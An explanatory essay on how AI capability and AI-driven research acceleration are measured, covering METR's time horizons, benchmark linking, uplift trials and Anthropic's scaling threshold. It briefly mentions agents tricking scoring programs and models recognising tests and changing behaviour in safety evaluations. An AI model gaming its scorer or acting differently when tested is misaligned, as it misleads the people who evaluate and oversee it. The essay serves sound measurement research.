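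## Using AI capability tests after they run out of hard tasks

Computing power limits how much work AI systems can do, but chip counts don't measure how difficult that work could be. Researchers measure this by scoring AI systems on tasks, but most of these tests stop being informative within a few years. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) tracks scores on the exam benchmark MMLU from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no system can score much above 93% without cheating. The leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and chance could explain the differences between them.

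When a harder exam replaces an old one, scores on the two are not comparable. On Humanity's Last Exam, published in early 2025, the best score rose from 13.4% to 44.7% in about a year. The percentages don't show whether that was a bigger advance than the one on MMLU. METR designed its time horizon to avoid this problem by expressing ability in hours of human work.

### From human hours to a time horizon

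*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR describes how it calculates this horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR first pays skilled professionals, mostly programmers, to attempt each task as fast as they can. It then sets the task's human time to the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the human time is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or 4 hours. If a fourth person gives up after 10 hours, METR leaves that time out.

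Next, an AI agent attempts every task six times. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR then fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t.

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so in using this equation we assume that each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by the same number. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%. The odds are then 1 and their logarithm is 0, so log₂ t = a/b.

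Suppose an agent gets these results:

| Human time | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 6 |
| 1 hour | 67% | 2 |
| 4 hours | 40% | 2/3 |
| 16 hours | 18% | 2/9 |

The odds of success fall by a factor of three each time the task gets four times as long. With t in hours, the log-odds of success are 0.69 − 0.55 log₂ t, which gives a 50% success rate at 2.4 hours and 80% at 25 minutes.

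The 2.4 hours measure task difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% for each. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

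The curve has only two parameters, a and b, so it can fit the data badly. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, which lowered the whole curve. The 80% horizon is even less reliable. METR (2026) explains that better results on very hard tasks can shorten this horizon, because they flatten the curve and reduce the success rate it predicts for easy tasks.

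### One task could move the result by hours

The method needs tasks that the best models fail. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and relied on estimates for the others.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, already solved some of the hardest tasks. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons more than earlier models'. The correction reduced the recent estimates by up to 20%.

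That month METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the interval covers nearly ten months of progress. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable.

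This ceiling looks different from MMLU's, where scores bunch together near the top. A time horizon can keep rising because the curve extends beyond the longest tasks, but the interval around it widens. Someone who looked only at the central estimates could mistake the extra noise for faster progress. The lower end of the interval is less affected, because successes on long tasks still show that a model is at least fairly capable. METR thought the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, but could not measure how much more capable it was.

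### METR's update of November 2026

METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026 and published its next major update on 20 November. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would have more than tripled in between. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they warn in the rest of the title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

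The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report from The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported in March 2025.

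Results were weaker on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

But models did improve at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. This rating seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can be above METR's bar without being one that its staff would use. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Expert grading is slow, its results depend on the graders' standards, and a rating such as "borderline" can't be converted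 into hours.

The update suggests a steep, continuing rise in AI performance on tasks with checkable answers. For tasks that require judgement, it indicates only the direction of change, because two ratings a year apart cannot show a growth rate.

### The growth rate and the number of hours

Kinniment and colleagues ran their own robustness checks. Outside researchers who reanalysed METR's earlier public data mostly confirmed the rapid growth but questioned the exact hours.

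*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published nine days after the update, questioned METR's treatment of human task times as exactly known. Some tasks had only a few successful human attempts, and others had none. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the intervals around models' horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the times of successful attempts understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. If the recorded times were all wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

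Doubling times are more reliable because a constant proportional error cancels out, as in the Zimbabwean inflation estimates. If every true horizon is 2.3 times the published one, the doubling time is unchanged, and models reach a given level 1.2 doublings earlier than the published figures imply, or about four months at the current rate.

An error that grows with task length would distort the measured doubling time. Suppose METR's best programmers tend to do the longest tasks, so that a task recorded as 8 hours would take a typical programmer 16, while a task recorded as 1 hour would take 1. If the length of task AI can complete rises from 1 to 8 recorded hours in a year, it appears to double three times, or once every four months. The true rise is from 1 to 16 hours, which is four doublings, or one every three months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

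The choice of tasks can also change the estimated growth rate. When METR moved to the larger suite in January, it retested 14 models. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. These changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The intervals around the two figures overlap, but METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulties. A growth rate is therefore easier to trust when every model compared has attempted the same tasks.

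Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether every doubling of the time humans need for a task adds the same amount of difficulty. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, with 26 AI models as the test-takers and METR's 228 tasks as the questions. They fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time, so that the increase per doubling could vary.

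The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The flexible models also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the standard method on all 12 measures, though the improvement came largely from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

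Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated runs on the same task gave the same result more often than independent runs would. In 83% of the sets of runs on the same task, all the runs succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Running a model six times on one task is therefore much less informative than running it once on six tasks, so the shortage of long tasks is worse than it looks from the number of runs.

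One of their results partly supports METR's chart. When they plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into hours, and rescaled the result, it almost exactly matched METR's original curve. The chart may be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its labels in hours are wrong. But the relation between hours and difficulty may not stay close to a straight line for tasks longer than those in the suite, which went up to about 30 hours. If difficulty levelled off again between one week and one month, for example, horizons would jump without a comparable gain in ability.

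Extending the trend into the future is riskier still. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four plausible curves to METR's data. The curves fit about equally well and agree about the past, but they diverge strongly afterwards. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) adds that horizon curves do not show how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task, which would matter for predicting performance on longer ones. Repeated runs can help answer that question.

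*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January forecast that the time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too low. The horizon reported in November was a working week, or about 40 hours. In this case progress was faster than an informed forecaster expected, so uncertainty about the trend is no reason to assume a slowdown.

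### How an index joins benchmarks together

No single benchmark can measure both GPT-3 and the models of late 2026 well. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ho and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this by using item-response theory and linking many benchmarks through models tested on more than one. As Nguyen and Fithian explain, the index doesn't tie ability to an outside unit such as human time, which lets it combine very different tests but makes its numbers harder to interpret.

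The index treats a model's score as depending on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

The slope s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores.

Take three models and two benchmarks, with s equal to 1 throughout. The easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0.

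| | Score on easy benchmark | Score on hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Middle model | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| New model | not tested | 88% | 4 |

A score of 50% means that a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so the old model's capability is 0. A score of 88% means that capability exceeds difficulty by 2, so the middle model's capability is 2. Because the middle model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty is also 2, and the new model, which scores 88% on it, has a capability of 4. The index can therefore compare the old and new models even though they were never tested on the same benchmark.

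The comparison depends entirely on the middle model. Suppose some of the easy questions had leaked into its training data, and it would have scored 73% without the leak. Its capability would then be 1, the hard benchmark's difficulty would be 1, and the new model's capability would drop from 4 to 3, even though the new model's own score was accurate. Real data contain many linking models, so one bad score distorts the results less, but errors from leaks that affect a whole generation of models do not average out.

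Linking also works badly when scores are near the maximum. In the formula, raising a score from 97% to 99% adds 1.1 to a model's capability, about as much as raising it from 50% to 75%. A few wrongly marked questions could produce that difference. Linking two benchmarks well requires models that score in the middle range on both, so researchers have to introduce the hard benchmark before models reach the top of the easy one.

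The index's largest assumption is that one number can describe a model. If programming ability rises quickly and judgement slowly, the index will reflect whichever has more benchmarks, which is probably programming because it is much easier to test. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same change in temperature. If so, the index can be reasonable evidence that one model is better than another but poor evidence that progress has sped up.

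### Training on tasks that resemble the test

The simplest way for a benchmark score to lose its meaning is for the questions to leak. Leaks may have distorted Zhu's price index for AI models. To prevent leaks, benchmark designers can keep tasks private, and METR requires outside suppliers of models not to retain data from its tests.

Keeping the questions secret doesn't stop developers from training on similar ones. A critic quoted by Transformer, an AI news site, says the leading companies aggressively tune their models for the benchmarks behind several time-horizon estimates. If the critic is right, similar trends on different benchmarks only weakly confirm each other, because the same training could have raised scores on all of them.

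This can happen without any intention to cheat. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt tasks and reward the successes. This works best on tasks with answers a computer can check, which are also convenient for benchmarks. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark where models had no external tools and recent training had not prepared them in the same way. That comparison is suggestive at best, since the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

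Training on tasks similar to a benchmark's may produce a real skill, but the score misleads readers who take it as evidence of something broader. To estimate how narrow a gain is, a tester can write fresh tasks and run both a new model and an old one that predates the benchmark. Suppose the new model scores 80% on the public tasks and 60% on the fresh ones, while the old model scores 40% and 35%. The old model's drop suggests that the fresh tasks are harder by about 5 points. The other 15 points of the new model's 20-point drop probably reflect its familiarity with the benchmark. Models that recognise a test and change their behaviour create a separate problem, which matters most in safety tests.

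### From test tasks to a day's work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, all the necessary files and an automatic score. METR has found that AI agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole. It compares the people it times to new employees or freelancers, who know little about the project. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, and in some fields a horizon may not make sense. Nguyen and Fithian cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If two-hour tasks are about as hard for AI as ten-hour ones, the point at which the curve passes 50% means very little.

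OpenAI and Google have released data on how their models perform on internal company work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares these data with horizons derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using an 80% success rate. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also compares the internal figures with an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. That estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

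The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare a model with itself, but they are still uncertain. Converting index points into hours assumes that their relation holds beyond the range METR could measure reliably. The 80% horizon also comes from a curve with too few parameters, and *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. Some tasks that employees set may be impossible or badly described, so nobody would succeed at 80% of them. But these problems would have to be very large and all bias the ratios in the same direction to remove a 33-fold gap.

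In a more direct test, models would do tasks from an organisation's own work, and experienced staff would grade the results against the standard they expect of a colleague. Suppose two models have the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but one averages 80% in this test and the other 60%, and neither fully meets the standard on any task.

The 20-point gap would be good evidence that the index misses something employers care about, at least in that organisation's kind of work. The better model could average 80% and still never meet the standard if every result was mostly good but needed some correction. An employer could use the average to decide whether AI can help, but would need to know how often its work met the standard before leaving it unsupervised.

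Benchmark horizons can still help predict real work. If they stayed 33 times as long as real-work horizons, real-work horizons would double just as often but lag by about five doublings, or 18 months. Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October, but a few months of data cannot establish a trend, especially when staff at the companies supplying it may be giving AI harder tasks as it improves. Repeated trials on a stable sample of real work would be more informative.

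### Who will still do the work without AI?

Longer tests need longer human baselines, which are expensive. According to Lee, METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. METR has typically timed about four attempts at each task, so fifty such tasks would cost at least $1.6 million and take 32,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person. Many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part, and those willing may not be typical.

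METR's measurements of how long people take to complete tasks are biased in both directions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that the recorded times are too short for a typical person because METR relies on successful attempts and rewards speed. METR thinks its times are too long for an expert who already knows the project. The times therefore describe a particular group of people in a particular setting.

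A horizon compares AI with people working without it, who become harder to find as more programmers use AI. In METR's late-2025 trial of AI tools, for instance, developers were selective about the tasks they submitted. Changes in how people work can also distort a model's horizon even if the model stays the same. If someone secretly uses AI to finish a 10-hour task in 4 hours, the task will appear shorter and the horizon of any model that solves it will be too low. If people lose practice and need 13 hours without AI, the horizon will be too high.

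Testers can reuse the old human times for old tasks, but they have no times for tasks that nobody has attempted yet. They could also time people now on tasks that today's models cannot do, and save the results for testing later models. Another option is to time people working with a specified AI system. This would instead measure what a new model adds to the tools people already have, and the unit of measurement would change whenever the specified system changed.

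### What capability tests can still tell a reader

When a model reaches the ceiling of a test, the safest way to read its score is as a lower bound on its ability. If a model repeatedly completes a 30-hour programming task without tricks or leaked answers, it can do that task, whatever its average time horizon is. The lower end of Mythos Preview's interval, 8.5 hours, was useful even though the upper end was not. A low score is much weaker evidence and cannot safely rule out an ability, because the model may have had too few attempts or poor tools.

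Growth rates are usable over a period when the tasks stay the same and the leading models fail a fair number of them, but they apply only to the kind of task measured. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a set of mathematical programming problems, treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark, not as universal constants. It also found that a different curve gave very similar rankings of models. A reader can therefore be fairly confident that horizons on checkable software tasks have been growing several-fold a year, but much less confident about other fields or next year.

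Testers can compare models on fresh tasks without estimating how long a person would take to do them. Suppose two models attempt the same 50 new tasks. Both solve 16, neither solves another 16, only the first solves 14, and only the second solves 4. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time, so the first is probably better at this kind of work. This method keeps working as models improve, provided that somebody can still write tasks that separate them and judge the answers. Each set of tasks stays fresh only briefly, so testers should run the older models they want for comparison at the same time, before developers retire them.

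## Measuring how far AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies use their own systems to write code, run experiments and analyse results. Customers don't pay for this work directly, and a company may use a model for months before selling it, or never sell it. AI research could therefore speed up well before there was any unusual change in GDP, wages or employment. The speed-up could also compound, since a better model can help its makers build the next one sooner. Late figures would then be more misleading, because more would have changed since the period they cover.

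Uplift is the change in people's speed or output caused by giving them AI tools. It is easy to confuse with the pace of AI progress, which is how fast the models improve. Randomised trials are the standard way to measure uplift, but they depend on participants willing to work without AI.

### METR's two trials with programmers

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025, with experienced programmers who maintained open-source software. The programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

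In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with newer tools and 57 developers. METR (2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 developers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so these results alone cannot rule out that AI made no difference. Based on conversations with participants, METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it considers the trial only very weak evidence of how much more, because the people and tasks that AI helped most were probably missing from it. More developers than before refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30%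 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose every task takes 10 hours without AI. With AI, half of the tasks take 9 hours and the other half take 2, so the average saving is 45%. If developers submit only the first kind to a trial, it will measure a saving of 10%. That implies developers get 11% more done per hour, when they really get 82% more done.

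That example is more extreme than METR's trial, where the problem seemed to affect a minority of developers and tasks. But withholding even a few tasks can distort the estimate. If AI saves 80% of the time on 15% of tasks and 10% on the rest, the average saving is 20.5%. Withholding that 15% of tasks would cut the measured saving to 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so it is hard to tell how much of the reluctance came from developers' growing attachment to AI.

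Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once, which made their hours hard to record. If two tasks take 2 hours each by hand, and someone uses agents to finish both in the same 2 hours, a log of 2 hours per task will show no time saved, even though output per hour has doubled.

METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. That seems right for time saved, but less certain for value. Some developers chose different kinds of tasks because AI was good at them, and halving the time spent on a task that was hardly worth doing adds little value. The quality of the finished work also differed between the two conditions.

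### Other ways to run the experiment

METR lists six ways to continue, including shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. These would probably bring back some of the missing developers, but would become more expensive as AI improved, because developers would lose more by giving it up for a week.

Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but they would also make the results less realistic. METR's first trial let people work on their own projects for that reason. The average time saving would also depend on how many tasks of each kind the researchers put on the list.

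Researchers could instead assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but even more people would refuse to join. The results would also be less precise, because each developer would no longer serve as their own comparison. If the standard deviation of developers' speeds is 50% of the average, splitting 57 people into two groups gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 26 percentage points, however many tasks each person completes.

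The remaining three options don't require anyone to work without AI. METR could observe how developers use AI, send them questionnaires, or test agents working alone. Observation shows how widely people use the tools. For example, METR says Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes about 4% of the code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. But that figure doesn't show how long the same work would have taken without AI. Developers could estimate that time in questionnaires, though METR's first trial showed that such estimates can be quite unreliable. Tests of agents working alone don't measure how much agents help developers, since a developer may benefit greatly from an agent that could not finish the job unaided.

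Short, well-paid experiments on fixed tasks look like the best of these for measuring uplift. They would not represent a normal working week, but researchers could repeat them with each generation of tools and at least know which tasks they were comparing.

### Counting code and papers

Counting output doesn't require a comparison group without AI. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines measure quantity and not quality. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, which removes one reason to inflate the count. But the count can still be inflated if AI writes longer code than a person would for the same purpose.

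Coding is only part of research, so the eightfold increase in code does not mean an eightfold increase in research. If each line is as useful as before, though, the uplift is more than twofold in every economic model that Kwa (2026) tried. Kwa, a METR researcher, was giving a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree.

The same increase in lines of code can mean a modest or a large rise in research output, depending on the quality of the code. In a simple model, research output is the square root of useful code multiplied by all other work. If lines of code rise eightfold, other work stays the same, and new lines are worth as much as old ones, research output rises 2.8 times (√8). If the average new line is worth half as much as an old one, output only doubles. If it is worth a quarter as much, output rises 1.4 times.

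Counts of research papers have similar faults. AI makes papers easier to write, and a team can split one study into five papers. If a publisher then limits how many papers each author may submit, that limit may make the count level off. AI companies also have a commercial reason to keep their most useful methods secret, so they could publish less while their research sped up.

### Why faster researchers do not mean equally fast progress

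Even a perfect measure of uplift would not give the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives an example in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year. Together, these gains have the same effect as nine times as much compute. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which requires the equivalent of 81 times as much compute.

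For the combined pace of progress in compute and algorithms to double while compute still only triples each year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient each year instead of three times. Since 27 is 3³, that is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more labour it takes to speed up algorithmic progress. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so extra labour has diminishing returns. If labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Increasing that pace two to three times then takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Good ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra estimates that sustaining doubled progress takes perhaps ten times as much effective labour.

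In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra thinks the two numbers match surprisingly well. The match is weak support for either, because the calculation depends heavily on how important labour is assumed to be. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, staff would have to work 21 times as fast if the exponent on labour is 0.3, about 6 times as fast if it is 0.5, and 3.7 times as fast if it is 0.7.

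### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Another approach is to measure progress in the models and then estimate how much of it came from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did it. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

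METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

Outsiders could not have calculated this from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models' scores could also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Scores from unreleased models made a lasting change in the rate more plausible. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so the series could include models that never went on sale.

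The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well. Many of the benchmarks are also close to their ceilings. After considering other evidence too, most of the METR team settled on "around twice" the old rate, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

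When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an online thread begun in 2024, suggests a third. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit from the same training methods a year later. Epoch AI found some support for this. Separate trends for reasoning and other models fitted three capability measures best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The idea would also explain the lower estimate for all developers, because a baseline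 starting in March 2024 already includes much of OpenAI's faster period.

METR partly agrees about the beginning of the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributes most of the acceleration in October 2026, perhaps 80%, to AI, though it calls this estimate very uncertain. If the 80% is taken literally, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, since 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72.

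Readers cannot check that share. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible and probably sincere, but the public still cannot see most of the case against nostalgebraist's explanation.

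METR's judgement is also easier to trust because it kept control of its conclusions and because, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected much acceleration, so it was not just confirming what it already believed. But METR depends on companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose some by criticising redactions. One team member had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review that person's work.

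### Had Anthropic crossed its factor of two?

Anthropic made the pace of progress a formal threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. One way to meet it is for AI to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, for which several conditions must hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as in the best extended period before AI contributed much to research. An extended period covers at least three generations of models.
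- AI's work on research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

In August 2026 the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The technology news site SiliconANGLE noted that Anthropic was less confident of this than before. Brinsa reports that Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

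METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The threshold is meant as an early warning, so models can cross it while the risk is still low.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, goes further and concludes from its October findings that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

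METR's main estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled. If we treat its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a probability distribution around 1.9, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true rate is above two. That figure leaves out uncertainty about the choice of models and assumptions. The answer also depends on the baseline. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, the pace could be twice that period's average without being twice the best earlier rate.

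The wording still favours Cotra somewhat. Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, not observe one, so a company that measures 1.9 and expects its next models to speed research up further has probably met the first condition. AI also doesn't have to account for the whole doubling. Given METR's evidence, "probably crossed, or about to be" seems fairer than a firm yes or no.

The company that calculates the figure also faces the consequences of crossing the threshold, which is the situation Campbell warned about. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had recently replaced simpler threshold definitions with more detailed ones. More detail makes a threshold easier to check, but changing the definition makes it hard to compare conclusions across reports. Publishing an estimate and its interval, calculated the same way each time, would be more useful than stating whether the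 figure is above or below two.

### What companies could record

An assessment like METR's takes months and is out of date soon afterwards. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies, governments or outside researchers could track regularly. Most of them, including the five in the table below, relate to how much of the research AI is doing. None of the five passes all six questions posed at the start.

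| Metric | Does the link hold? | Who could move it? | Who is missing? | Do the categories fit? | Is there a ceiling? | Delay, and who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | Weak, since hiring can rise with automation | Managers, by changing job titles | Contractors | "Researcher" is vague | Cannot fall below zero | Short; outsiders can estimate it |
| Researchers' time | Fair for single tasks | Staff, if managers judge them by it | People who have left | Poorly, when agents run in the background | Hand coding cannot fall below 0% | Very short; staff may object |
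| Use of computing power | Fair, until efficiency changes | Managers, by relabelling jobs | Work on outside suppliers' machines | Training and use overlap | Share cannot pass 100% | Short; the company can withhold it |
| Capital share of research spending | Weak, since prices affect it | Accountants | Unpaid or shared resources | Research and product costs overlap | Flattens near 100% | Months; commercially sensitive |
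| Staff surveys | Weak for output | Staff, at no cost | People who don't reply | "Productivity" is vague | The highest answer on the form | Days; the company can stop asking |

Headcount is the easiest indicator to collect and perhaps the easiest to misread. Chan and colleagues suggest that fewer researchers would indicate more automation, but headcount could rise through most of the transition and fall only near the end. If AI makes each researcher more valuable, a company may hire more of them. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind Anthropic's speed-up.

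Time records, which Chan and colleagues would collect with tracking software, are more specific. If researchers used to spend 40% of their week writing code and now spend 5%, while the company produces more code, AI is very probably writing it. Once coding takes so little of their time, the records can show little more about AI's effect on coding, but they could still show which task researchers hand over next.

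Automation would show up as a larger share of computing power going to internal inference, which means running finished models for the company's own work. The share alone can understate the growth in internal use. If it rises from 10% to 20% while total computing power grows 2.5-fold, internal use grows fivefold, so companies should publish both the share and the total. Outsiders also depend on the company's willingness to share these figures. Halfway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

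The capital share here means spending on computing as a percentage of all AI research spending. Like the national figure, it can change even when AI is doing the same share of the work. A company that spends $4 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff has a capital share of 80%. If chip prices halve and the company uses as many chips as before, the share falls to 67%. Doubling every salary instead would have the same effect. A bigger training run raises the share even if people do all the research. When the share is close to 100%, the ratio of computing to staff costs shows changes more clearly, since a rise in the share from 95% to 97.5% roughly doubles the ratio, from 19 to 39.

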